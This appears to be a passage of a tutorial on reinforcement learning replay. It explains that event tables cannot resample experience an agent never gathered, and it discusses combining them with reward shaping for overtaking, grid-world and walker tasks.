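Comparing predicted and measured changes in return, as in the earlier check, also shows whether a table has worked. If the critic's prediction for smaller torques is still wrong when each batch contains plenty of gentle steps, further resampling is unlikely to help.

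### When there is nothing to replay

Resampling can't supply experience that the agent has never gathered. If a walker has only ever taken forceful steps, its table for gentle walking is empty, and sampling that table twenty times as often adds no data.

The overtaking experiment shows a milder form of this problem. When Kompella and colleagues raised the slipstream threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the agent had to drive very close to the other car to trigger the event, which it rarely did early in training. Results then varied much more between runs, depending on how soon the agent first triggered the event, but they still varied less than with uniform sampling.

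Event tables therefore combine well with methods that change what the agent does. In one of the grid worlds, Kompella and colleagues added a small extra reward for reaching the gap between two rooms, designed to leave the best policy unchanged. The extra reward led the agent to the gap sooner, and the event tables then spread the value of what it found there to earlier states. The combination learned faster than either method alone.

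For the walker, a temporary increase in the energy weight or a few hundred episodes with smaller torques could serve the same purpose as the extra reward. An event table would then keep the low-torque steps in the training batches after the original weight and policy are restored.
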